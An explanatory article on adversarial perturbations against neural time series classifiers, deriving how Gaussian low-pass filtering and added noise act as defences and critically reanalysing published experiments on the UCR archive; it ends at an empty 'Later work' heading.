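# Random noise and low-pass filtering as defences against adversarial attacks on time series classifiers

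## Time series classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the two defences

A time series classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a sequence of measurements ordered in time. Hospitals, factories and electricity companies produce many such sequences, and neural networks are commonly used to classify them. Like networks that classify images, these networks can be made to give a wrong label by a small, calculated change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation. Two defences that require little computation alter the input before the network receives it. One adds random noise, and the other applies a low-pass filter, which weakens fast fluctuations in the series. Researchers disagree about how much protection either defence gives, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the attacker made the perturbation and what the attacker knew about the defence.

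### From a heartbeat to a label

Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, illustrates time series classification with electrocardiograms. A neural network is trained on labelled recordings from healthy people and from patients with heart disease to predict whether a new recording contains a pathology. Each recording is a list of $T$ voltages, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, one for each time step. The network assigns a probability to each label, and $f(x)$ is the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss $J(x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability.

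Most networks in this literature use convolution, in which a short row of weights slides along the series and responds to one local shape, such as the steep spike in a heartbeat. Three architectures appear repeatedly.

- ResNet, the residual network, stacks nine convolutional layers in three blocks, with shortcuts that carry each block's input past it.
- InceptionTime is an ensemble of several networks modelled on Google's Inception image classifier, and each applies filters of different lengths side by side.
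- LSTM-FCN joins a plain stack of three convolutional layers to a long short-term memory, a component that processes the series one step at a time.

Researchers mostly test on the UCR archive, a public collection from the University of California, Riverside. Its 2018 version has 128 datasets of univariate series (one measured value per time step), each split into a training set and a test set. The data include heartbeats, engine noise, household electricity use and the spectra of coffee beans. Some older studies used an earlier version with 85 datasets.

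### What counts as a small change

An adversarial perturbation is a series $r$ of the same length as $x$, small beside it, for which $f(x + r) \neq f(x)$. Two measures of size are in common use:

$$\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^2}, \qquad \|r\|_\infty = \max_t |r_t|.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change at any single time step, while the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at all steps. Both depend on the units of measurement, so researchers usually normalise each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a common choice, is then a tenth of the series' original standard deviation. If an attacker changes every value of a normalised 500-step series by exactly 0.1, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 2.2, compared with about 22.4 for the series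 itself. A single spike of height 2.2 has the same ℓ2 norm but would be easy to see in a heartbeat recording.

The effect of an attack also depends on whether it is applied before or after normalisation. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that helps operators at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, align crystals in the Large Hadron Collider. The software normalises each window of readings and pads it with zeros to a fixed length. A physical disturbance changes the readings, so it passes through both operations. An attack computed directly on the normalised values can alter the padding or produce an input that no possible readings would yield, and Fink and colleagues warn that this can cause severe errors in the estimated robustness. Normalisation also removes some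 disturbances entirely. For example, adding the same amount to every reading shifts the mean, which normalisation subtracts. Studies on the UCR archive generally add $r$ directly to the archive's series, without accounting for this preprocessing.

The definition assumes that the correct label stays the same, so that a cardiologist would still read the altered heartbeat as healthy. People can check this at a glance for a photograph, but not for many time series. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) checked some twenty UCR datasets with a second classifier, which gives each series the label of its nearest neighbour. On most datasets the majority of series kept their label after the attack, but on three the classifier put all the perturbed series in a single class. They conclude that the attack had changed the true class in those three datasets, although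 it may have misled the second classifier too.

### How an attacker computes the perturbation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the standard explanation of why small perturbations can have a large effect on a classifier. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum, $w^\top x$, adding a perturbation $r$ changes the score by $w^\top r$. When no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can raise the score most by moving every value by exactly $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then changes by $\varepsilon m T$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight and $T$ is the length of the series, so the effect grows with the length of the series even though the limit per time step stays fixed.

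Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equally large, their typical effect is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{T}$, so on 500 time steps the computed perturbation does roughly 22 times as much as a random one. A classifier can therefore cope with ordinary measurement noise and still fail under attack. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave almost linearly over short distances, and on that basis they proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which puts the gradient of the loss in the place of the weights:

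$$r = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

The gradient is a list of $T$ numbers, one per time step, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as the value at that step increases. FGSM computes it only once.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio turned the single step into many small ones in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats

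$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the clipping operation pulls back to the limit any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. An attacker who lacks the true label $y$ uses the network's own prediction instead.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, has nearly the same form:

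$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest allowed point. When the only constraint is that each value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, $\Pi$ clips each change to that limit, and PGD is equivalent to BIM from a random starting point within the limit. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from small images, but time series researchers have largely adopted both the attack and the conjecture.

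Other attacks replace the hard limit with a penalty. The gradient method (GM) of Pialla and colleagues moves the network's output probabilities as far as possible from their original values while penalising the ℓ2 norm of $r$. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which also comes from work on images, looks for the $r$ with the smallest ℓ2 norm that produces a chosen wrong label. SWAP, designed for time series, swaps the ranks of the two most probable labels.

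Clipped attacks tend to add a sawtooth pattern that is easy to see on a smooth curve. BIM uses only the sign of the gradient, so each iteration moves every value up or down by the same $\alpha$. A value whose gradient keeps its sign keeps moving the same way until clipping stops it at $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, and after hundreds of iterations much of $r$ tends to lie at these limits. Where the gradient changes sign between neighbouring time steps, $r$ jumps by as much as $2\varepsilon$, and it often jumps back a few time steps later. FGSM produces the same pattern in a single iteration, because its perturbation is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at practically every time step. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the sawtooth harder to see, but the attack then succeeds less often.

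Clipping can't fully explain the spikes and teeth, however. Pialla and colleagues also plotted perturbations from GM and Carlini–Wagner without clipping and still found them, though they were less noticeable with Carlini–Wagner. The gradient itself evidently jumps from one time step to the next. Smoother attacks exist, so an attack doesn't always need these jumps to succeed.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) showed that these methods work on time series. Earlier work had attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier on one simulated dataset; this paper reported the first attacks on a deep network across the UCR archive, which then held 85 datasets. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM lowered the accuracy of a ResNet by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. One illustration shows a heartbeat from the TwoLeadECG dataset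 with an FGSM perturbation too slight to notice. Short series were harder to attack, as expected from the linear argument: the shortest in the archive, electricity demand over 24 time steps, ranked as the second most resistant dataset. Adversarial attacks on time series are still studied much less than attacks on image recognition, and *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) calls the subject an emerging area.

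### Frequency

Fast fluctuations are those with a high frequency, measured here in cycles per time step. A sine wave that repeats every 20 time steps has a frequency of 0.05. The highest frequency a series can hold is 0.5, which occurs when the value goes up and down on alternate steps. Multiplying by the sampling rate converts these frequencies to hertz, so in an electrocardiogram with 250 readings per second, 0.05 is 12.5 hertz and 0.5 is 125 hertz.

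The Fourier transform breaks any series down into sine waves and gives the strength of each:

$$X_k = \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \, e^{-2\pi i k t / T}.$$

The size of $X_k$ is the strength of the component with frequency $k/T$, for $k$ from 0 up to $T/2$. A slow drift in the baseline of a heartbeat appears at the low end. Sharp corners need fast waves to build them, so a spike or a sawtooth reaches far up towards 0.5. The transform applies to a perturbation just as well as to a recording, and it preserves the sum of squares apart from a constant factor:

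$$\sum_t r_t^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} |R_k|^2,$$

where $R_k$ is the transform of $r$. One can therefore ask what share of a perturbation's squared ℓ2 norm lies above a given frequency. The ℓ∞ norm does not divide up in this way.

### The two defences as formulas

The noise defence returns

$$f(x + n), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each time step receives an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. This noise has the same expected strength at every frequency. Because the noise is redrawn each time, the same heartbeat may receive different labels. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, set $\sigma = 0.3$ against attackers limited to ±0.1, so the random change exceeds the attacker's largest possible change at about three in four time steps.

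The filter defence returns $f(Hx)$, where $H$ is a matrix that replaces each value by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. It involves no chance. A common choice takes the weights from a Gaussian bell curve with a spread of $s$ time steps, and such a filter multiplies a component of frequency $\nu$ by approximately

$$g(\nu) = e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 \nu^2}.$$

With $s = 1$, a wave of frequency 0.05 keeps about 95% of its height and one of frequency 0.5 keeps less than 1%. The filter's pass band is the range of frequencies it leaves almost unchanged. A Gaussian filter's response falls gradually, so the edge of its pass band is set by convention. Han used a kernel ten steps wide with a spread of 5. The weights at its ends are two thirds of those in the middle, so it is nearly a plain ten-step average, which is rather heavy filtering for a short series.

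Both defences rest on the hope that the alteration disturbs $r$ more than it disturbs the features that identify the class.

Studies apply the defences either only at inference or during training as well. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) tests filtering only at inference, with the defender filtering each input before it reaches the model. Han instead trained the classifier together with the noise or filter layer. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) did the same with five architectures on the 2018 archive. Training with the defence changes the network's weights as well as its input. If attacks then fail more often, either change may be responsible, so the result does not apply to a filter added to an already trained model. Even when trained in, the defences lowered accuracy on unattacked series. Han's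 InceptionTime scored 0.823 without a defence, 0.813 with the filter and 0.759 with the noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the effect of adding noise only during training. They trained an image network on inputs with random changes of up to $\varepsilon$, then attacked it with FGSM at the same $\varepsilon$, without adding noise at test time. The network misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained normally. Training with noise alone therefore gave almost no protection, though Han's noise is three times larger relative to the attack, and a 2014 image network differs greatly from InceptionTime.

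### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has access to the network itself, which Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, take to include the training data, training algorithm, architecture and weights. The attacker can use the weights to compute the gradients that FGSM, BIM and PGD require.

A black-box attacker knows less about the classifier, though definitions differ on how much less. Karim and colleagues allowed only the predicted labels in their black-box experiments. They trained a substitute network to imitate those labels, computed perturbations against the substitute, and found all 42 of their UCR datasets susceptible. Such attacks are possible because perturbations computed against one network often fool another. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested a fully convolutional network on series they had perturbed against ResNet, and its accuracy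 fell by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM.

Attackers also differ in whether they know about the defence. An oblivious attacker computes $r$ against the undefended model, by raising the loss at $x + r$. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and raises the loss at $H(x + r)$ if it is a filter, or at $x + r + n$ if it is added noise. An attacker with white-box access to the network can still be oblivious, for example by having every weight of a heartbeat classifier but not knowing that the hospital filters its recordings first.

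In image research, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes the development of defences, and of attacks that break them, as something of an arms race. Some of the defences it lists insert random steps, which give the attacker a wrong estimate of the gradient. This hinders the attacker only until they find a better estimate.

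Readers of time series studies often have to infer from the set-up whether the attacker accounts for the defence. The filtering test in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* reuses perturbations from the paper's earlier experiments, so its FGSM attacker is oblivious to the filter. Li and colleagues appear to run each step of the attack through the defence layer, which would make their attacker adaptive, at least against the filter. It is less clear whether their attacker is adaptive against noise, because a gradient computed through one random draw may not suit the next.

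## The case that filtering and noise remove what attacks depend on

FGSM and BIM produce jagged perturbations, while a heartbeat or a day's electricity demand mostly changes slowly. If a classifier errs because of the jagged part, weakening fast fluctuations with a low-pass filter should undo the attack and leave most of the recording intact. Noise may have the same effect because it masks the fast fluctuations, and a network trained on noisy series has to stop relying on them.

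Both defences also add little training time. In Han's timings, InceptionTime took 7% longer to train with a noise layer and 13% longer with a smoothing layer. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, also trains the network on freshly attacked series, and it took 22 times as long as ordinary training.

### What a Gaussian filter takes away

A Gaussian filter of width $s$ replaces each value by $\sum_j h_j x_{t-j}$, where the weights $h_j$ are proportional to $e^{-j^2/2s^2}$ and add up to 1. Suppose the input is a pure wave, $\cos(2\pi\nu t)$. Expanding $\cos(2\pi\nu(t-j))$ gives a cosine term and a sine term, and the sine terms cancel because the filter gives equal weight to the values $j$ steps before and $j$ steps after. This leaves

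$$\sum_j h_j \cos\big(2\pi\nu(t-j)\big) = \Big[\sum_j h_j \cos(2\pi\nu j)\Big]\cos(2\pi\nu t).$$

The wave keeps its frequency and its timing, and only its height changes, by the factor in square brackets. This factor is the filter's gain. Putting an integral over the bell curve in place of the sum gives

$$g(\nu) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-u^2/2s^2} \cos(2\pi\nu u)\, du.$$

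Differentiating with respect to $\nu$ and integrating by parts yields $g'(\nu) = -4\pi^2 s^2 \nu\, g(\nu)$. Since $g(0) = 1$, the solution is

$$g(\nu) = e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 \nu^2}.$$

Doubling the width raises the gain to the fourth power, so a modest widening removes much more.

With $s = 1$, the central weight is about 0.40, its two neighbours are about 0.24 each and the next two are about 0.05 each. A perturbation that repeats every 50 time steps keeps about 99% of its height, one that repeats every 4 steps keeps about 29%, and one that alternates at every step keeps about 1.4%. The last figure is calculated directly from the weights. The formula gives only 0.7% because it replaces the sum with an integral, which is a poor approximation when the wave changes sign at each step. If an attacker moves the values up and down by 0.1 on alternate steps, the filter reduces the change to about 0.0014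 before it reaches the classifier.

Few attacks alternate so regularly. A perturbation of ±0.1 with random signs has the same expected strength at every frequency, and the filter with $s = 1$ reduces its squared ℓ2 norm to 28% of the original and the norm itself to 53%.

How much this helps depends on which frequencies the classifier responds to. Take a linear classifier for two classes with the score $m(x) = w^\top x + b$, signed so that it is positive when the label is right, and call this score the margin. A perturbation $r$ moves the margin by

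$$w^\top r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} \overline{W_k}\, R_k,$$

where $W_k$ and $R_k$ are the Fourier transforms of the weights and the perturbation, and the bar marks the complex conjugate. Filtering the input multiplies each term of the sum by the gain at that frequency. The attack loses whatever it had gained from frequencies with a small $g$ and keeps practically everything it had gained from slow ones. A filter added to a finished classifier is therefore a good defence on two conditions: the attack must get its effect from fast fluctuations, and the correct label must not depend on them.

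Image researchers have made the same argument with measurements. In *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023) blurred a picture and an FGSM perturbation with Gaussian filters of increasing width, and used the scalar product to measure how similar each remained to its unblurred original. The perturbation lost similarity faster than the picture did. Beyond a width of 10 pixels, the blurred perturbation had almost no similarity to the original, although the overall shapes in the picture were still recognisable. They then trained networks on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures and tested 441 combinations of attack strength and filter width for each pairing of network and dataset. Accuracy under attack rose as the filter widened, then fell once the blur began to remove the objects' features.

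In these tests, Ziyadinov and Tereshonok added the perturbation before filtering, so the attacker did not account for the filter. They also concede that the technique will not work well against low-frequency attacks and name two existing kinds.

Lin, Kasra Ahmadi and Jiang (2020), in *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, also blame high frequencies, but they mean those in the Fourier transform of the network itself, treated as a function of its input. These components make the output change abruptly when the input changes slightly, even if the input is smooth. Averaging smooths them out, and the paper reports that this defends against 80–96% of adversarial images while reducing performance on clean images by less than 2%. The result supports smoothing the classifier, which is closer to averaging over noise than to filtering a recording.

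### Noise at the moment of classification

For noise the mechanism is less obvious, and the linear classifier shows why. If the defender adds $n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ to an attacked series, the margin becomes

$$m(x + r + n) = m(x) + w^\top r + w^\top n.$$

The attack's contribution, $w^\top r$, is still there in full. The noise only adds a random term with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2$, so the label comes out right with probability

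$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m(x) + w^\top r}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For example, with 500 time steps and weights of equal size, scaled so that $\lVert w\rVert_2 = 1$, FGSM with a limit of 0.1 lowers the margin by about 2.24. Noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, Han's setting, typically moves it by only about 0.3 in either direction. If the clean margin is 2.0, the attack lowers it to −0.24, and noise restores the correct classification in about 22% of draws. If the clean margin is 2.5, the attack alone fails and leaves a margin of 0.26, but adding noise makes the classifier wrong in about 19% of draws. If the clean margin is 1.0, the attack succeeds practically every time, even with noise.

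Noise at inference makes the outcome near the boundary random, which can hurt the defender as easily as help. It helps against attacks that stop just past the boundary, since a new draw of noise then restores the right label almost half the time. In the linear case, averaging the margin over many draws removes even this benefit, and *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test of a random defence must use such an average, with enough draws to be accurate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which examines a series of defences for image networks, concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to include it.

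Han argues on theoretical grounds that random layers also make the attacker's gradient less effective. Without a defence, the attacker moves the input along the gradient, and the output changes by roughly the product of the gradient with itself, which is as large as it can be. With a random layer, the attacker computes the gradient under one random draw and the network classifies under another. The two gradients no longer line up, so their product is smaller.

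The argument holds only if the network's gradient changes noticeably from one noise draw to the next. In a linear classifier, the gradient is $w$ whatever the noise, so gradients from different draws stay aligned. In a deep network the effect may be real, but it depends on how sharply the network curves over a distance of about $\sigma$. A fixed filter involves no random draws, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

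### Training with noise

Noise has a better justification when the network also trains on it. Suppose a linear model learns to predict a label $y$ by least squares, from series with fresh noise added each time. The noise has mean 0 and is independent of everything else, so the expected error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w^\top(x+n))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - w^\top x)^2\big] + \sigma^2 \lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

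Training with noise is thus the same as training without it and paying a penalty for large weights. To find where the penalty falls, split the series into its frequencies and assume that the components at different frequencies are uncorrelated. Let $S(\nu)$ be the signal's power at frequency $\nu$, in units in which the noise has power $\sigma^2$ at every frequency, and let $c(\nu)$ be the covariance of that component with the label. The best weight without noise is $c(\nu)/S(\nu)$, and with noise it is $c(\nu)/(S(\nu)+\sigma^2)$. Noise therefore multiplies each weight by

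$$\frac{S(\nu)}{S(\nu) + \sigma^2}.$$

Engineers know this factor as the gain of the Wiener filter, which recovers a signal from noise.

Noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ has a power of 0.09. At frequencies where the signal has a power of 10, the model's weight keeps 99% of its size. It keeps half at a signal power of 0.09, a tenth at 0.01 and about 1% at 0.001. Most natural series are weak at high frequencies, so the noise shrinks the model's high-frequency weights most.

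Those weights can make a model easier to attack, because a weak component needs a large weight to influence the label. Suppose a model gives weight 1 to a slow component with power 10 and weight 5 to a fast one with power 0.01. In a typical series, the slow component contributes about 3.2 to the score and the fast one 0.5. An attacker who adds 0.1 to the fast component moves the score by 0.5, five times as far as the same change to the slow component would. Training with noise reduces the fast weight to 0.5, so the same attack moves the score by 0.05. The slow component still contributes about 3.1, so the model is ten times less sensitive to this attack and keeps most of the information it used to tell the classes apart.

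Training with noise also adapts to the data, which a low-pass filter can't do. If the classes differ in a rapid but strong vibration, as they might in engine recordings, training with noise barely changes the weights on that vibration, whereas a low-pass filter weakens it along with everything else at that frequency.

Training on filtered series can also undo the filter's protection. A linear model can learn weights $1/g(\nu)$ times as large, so that the filter and model together compute exactly what the unfiltered model would have computed and are just as exposed to attack. With $s = 1$, the weights must be 3.4 times as large for a wave that repeats every 4 steps, which is easy to learn. For a wave that alternates at every step they must be about 70 times as large, and a limited number of training steps or a penalty on the weights may well prevent that. The protection therefore depends on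 how much of the filtering the network learns to reverse.

This analysis assumes a linear model and squared error. Deep networks are nonlinear and usually trained with a different loss, so the predictions should be checked against experiments. For example, training with noise should force the attacker to use larger perturbations, while training with a filter may or may not.

### Li and colleagues' experiment

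Li and colleagues compared the two defences on all 128 datasets of the UCR archive. They used InceptionTime and LSTM-FCN, along with ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network; MACNN, a convolutional network with an attention mechanism; and TS2V, which builds on a method for learning general-purpose representations of time series. They trained three versions of each network: one without a defence, one with a layer that adds white noise and one with a layer that applies a Gaussian filter. They then ran five attacks on each version.

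Li and colleagues begin their explanation of the results with autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series matches a copy of itself shifted by $\tau$ time steps. Values at small shifts describe local structure, such as the shape of a single spike, and values at large shifts describe global structure, such as the rhythm of the beats. They conclude that small networks rely more on local information than on global information, and that attacks exploit this.

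To show what the defences change, the researchers plotted the autocorrelation of a series before and after adding noise. In the noisy series, the value at a shift of 0 stood apart from the rest. Without that point, the remaining values had much the same slope in both versions, and the autocorrelation of the autocorrelation was almost identical. They infer that the defences spoil local information but leave global information intact, and that a sufficiently complex network learns to use the global information.

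But the plot would look much the same for any series. Independent noise is uncorrelated with itself at every shift except 0, where it adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance. In a series with variance 1 and noise of $\sigma = 0.3$, every normalised value beyond the first is divided by 1.09, a drop of about 8%. This follows from the definition of white noise and doesn't depend on a network. The plot is compatible with the idea that networks rely more on global information under noise, but it isn't evidence for it.

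Four of the five attacks are forms of SWAP, which Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, designed to disturb the network's output as little as possible. Earlier gradient methods for time series picked a wrong label at random and pushed its probability towards 1. SWAP takes the second most probable label and aims only to lift it just past the first. If a network gives three labels the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the attack divides the total of the top two, 0.95, in the proportion 48 to 52, which gives the target 0.456, 0.494 and 0.05. It then changes the series step by step to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

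$$D = \sum_i p_i^{*} \log \frac{p_i^{*}}{p_i(x+r)},$$

where $p^{*}$ is the target and $p(x+r)$ is the network's output. A second version, SWAP(ℓ2), adds a penalty on the size of $r$.

Dong and colleagues ran SWAP for 1,000 iterations with a limit of 0.1 on InceptionTime and changed the predicted label in 53.4% of cases, compared with 43.5% for BIM. They also tested a gradient attack with a penalty on the perturbation's size, which succeeded in 37.4% of cases. Adding a penalty on jumps between neighbouring time steps lowered this to 32.4%. Forcing a perturbation to be smooth evidently makes an attack less effective, as the case for filtering requires.

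Li and colleagues tested two attacks of their own alongside PGD and the two versions of SWAP. The first, FFT (named after the fast Fourier transform), adds a term to SWAP that pushes the perturbation towards high frequencies, which should make the attack more effective if networks are most sensitive to fast fluctuations. The second, COS, adds a different regularisation term and hardly changes the results. They suggest that poorly chosen settings may be the reason.

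The table gives the attack success rate for SWAP and FFT, with the mean size of the successful perturbations in brackets.

| Network | SWAP, no defence | SWAP, noise | SWAP, filter | FFT, no defence | FFT, noise | FFT, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 0.736 (1.060) | 0.665 (1.550) | 0.693 (0.936) | 0.738 (0.740) | 0.667 (1.019) | 0.698 (0.615) |
| LSTM-FCN | 0.726 (1.150) | 0.644 (2.064) | 0.713 (0.851) | 0.729 (0.645) | 0.645 (1.084) | 0.717 (0.514) |
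| MACNN | 0.580 (0.831) | 0.559 (1.453) | 0.481 (0.930) | 0.594 (0.489) | 0.564 (0.967) | 0.486 (0.612) |
| ResNet18 | 0.907 (0.501) | 0.762 (1.296) | 0.807 (0.715) | 0.908 (0.323) | 0.763 (0.922) | 0.810 (0.601) |
| TS2V | 0.651 (1.361) | 0.540 (2.158) | 0.525 (1.883) | 0.653 (0.855) | 0.542 (1.307) | 0.524 (1.117) |

Both defences lowered the success rate of every attack on every network, including the three attacks that the table omits. Noise generally reduced PGD's success rate more than SWAP's. With noise, PGD's rate fell from 0.869 to 0.659 on ResNet18 and from 0.648 to 0.540 on InceptionTime. The effect of both defences was consistent but moderate. Averaged over the five networks, SWAP's success rate was 0.720 without a defence, 0.634 with noise and 0.644 with the filter.

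On unattacked series, noise reduced the accuracy of InceptionTime, LSTM-FCN and MACNN. The filtered networks did slightly better than the noisy ones. Li and colleagues take this to mean that discarding fast fluctuations does less damage than replacing them with false ones. TS2V's test accuracy instead improved when it trained with a defence.

### Does the explanation fit the numbers?

Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that attacks exploit high-frequency information, which the filter removes and noise masks. They consider noise the stronger defence, and it was for InceptionTime, LSTM-FCN and ResNet18 under all five attacks. The filter did better on MACNN under all five attacks and on TS2V under all except SWAP(ℓ2). Under SWAP, the two defences differ by one percentage point on average, while the differences between networks are much larger. The filter lowered SWAP's success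 rate by 12.6 percentage points on TS2V but only 1.3 on LSTM-FCN.

The FFT attack gives a more direct test because it adds a term to SWAP that pushes perturbations towards the frequencies the defences are meant to disrupt. On undefended networks, its success rate was 0.001 to 0.003 higher than SWAP's, except on MACNN, where it was 0.014 higher. The smaller differences mean very little without error margins. However, the FFT attack's successful perturbations were 30% to 44% smaller than SWAP's. The penalty in SWAP(ℓ2) also made perturbations smaller, but it lowered the success rate by 18 points on MACNN and 21 on TS2V, while the FFT term did not lower it. High-frequency perturbations therefore seem to achieve more for their size on undefended networks. Consistent with this, *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) reports that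 a later attack, also confined to high frequencies, produced perturbations about 17.4% smaller than those of earlier attacks at comparable success rates.

The defences lowered the success rates of plain SWAP and the FFT attack almost equally. If they worked by removing high frequencies, they should have lowered the FFT attack's more. The filter lowered SWAP's success rate by 4.3 points and FFT's by 4.0 on InceptionTime, and by 10.0 and 9.8 points on ResNet18. Noise lowered both rates by 7.1 points on InceptionTime and 14.5 on ResNet18. The largest difference between the two attacks' reductions, for either defence, was 0.9 points, on MACNN.

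Perturbation sizes are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. A perturbation concentrated in the frequencies that a filter removes would have to be larger to succeed, but FFT still needed smaller perturbations than SWAP on filtered networks, by 34% on InceptionTime and 41% on TS2V. Its advantage shrank substantially only on ResNet18, from 36% to 16%.

On TS2V, the FFT attack's rate fell below SWAP's with the filter (0.524 against 0.525) but stayed above it with noise (0.542 against 0.540). Li and colleagues take this to show that the filter deletes the fast fluctuations, while noise only covers them, so a network able to remove noise could still find them. The differences are too small to support either claim.

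Several things could explain why the filter didn't affect the high-frequency attack more than the others. An attacker who takes the filter into account can move the perturbation to frequencies that get through, even when the attack's objective includes a term favouring high frequencies. The filter may also have been weak, and Li and colleagues don't give its width. Or the networks may have learned during training to amplify the frequencies the filter weakened, as the linear model could.

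The perturbation sizes offer some support for this last possibility. Li and colleagues write that the defences reduced the attacks' success and increased the size of successful perturbations. For noise this is true in all 25 combinations of network and attack, which agrees with the linear analysis. For the filter it is true of MACNN, ResNet18 and TS2V, but on InceptionTime and LSTM-FCN the successful perturbations became smaller under every attack. The clearest case is LSTM-FCN under SWAP, where the mean perturbation fell from 1.150 to 0.851 and the attack's success rate hardly changed, so the filter seems to have given the network almost no protection.

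Li and colleagues also looked separately at cases where a very small perturbation, below 0.1, had been enough to fool a network. In these cases, fooling the filtered networks took noticeably larger perturbations than fooling the undefended or noisy ones. A filter may therefore stop the smallest attacks even where it does little against larger ones.

These averages should be read with some caution because they cover only successful attacks. If a defence blocks the attacks that needed the largest perturbations, the average falls even though no attack has become easier. Noise may instead inflate the average, because each new draw slightly changes the gradient. The attack then takes a less direct path and may end with a larger perturbation than it needed.

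Li and colleagues also say that networks designed to capture global information resist attacks better, and they give TS2V as their example. But SWAP had a lower success rate against MACNN, which they group with the lighter networks, than against TS2V, both without a defence and with the filter.

### The attacker's gradient and the success rate

The attack probably adapted to the filter, because its gradient appears to have been computed through the defence layer. Li and colleagues' diagram places this layer in front of the classifier, in the forward pass used for both training and attack. A gradient computed from that pass would normally include the layer, although they never state that theirs did. The perturbation sizes at least indicate that they computed new attacks for each defended network. On ResNet18, the mean size under SWAP rose from 0.501 to 1.296 with noise, which could hardly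 have happened if they had reused perturbations.

When the defence was noise, the attacker may still have seen only one random draw at each step. Li and colleagues don't report the number of draws, the noise level, or whether they drew new noise when judging an attack's success. If they drew new noise, SWAP was at a particular disadvantage, because it is designed to move a series just past the decision boundary, where new noise often restores the original label.

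The success rate is ambiguous. Li and colleagues define it as the share of adversarial series that the network misclassifies, and they don't mention excluding series that it already misclassified before the attack. This affects the comparison between the defences, since noise causes more errors on clean series than the filter does. Han's clean accuracies for InceptionTime (0.823 undefended, 0.759 with noise and 0.813 with the filter) allow a rough calculation, though Han's settings may differ from theirs. If the rate under SWAP includes the earlier errors, the network labels 26.4% of series correctly under attack without a defence, 33.5% with noise and 30.7% with the filter. If it excludes them, the shares are about 21.7%, 25.4% and 25.0%, which puts noise only slightly ahead of the filter.

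In the first case, noise gains 7.1 points under attack and loses 6.4 on clean series, while the filter gains 4.3 and loses 1.0. Based on these figures, an operator who expects few attacks would probably choose the filter, even though attacks succeed less often against the noise defence.

SWAP's success rate was 0.736 here, compared with 0.534 in Dong and colleagues' original test on the same archive and network. The definition doesn't explain the difference. Adding all of InceptionTime's clean errors to the original figure brings it to 0.711 at most. Han, who also ran SWAP with a limit of 0.1, found that 53.7% of series ended up misclassified. Li and colleagues used their own implementation and don't state their limit, but their successful perturbations were larger on average, 1.060 compared with 0.766. They may have used a looser limit, in which case a defence could look better or worse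 under the usual one.

### Later work

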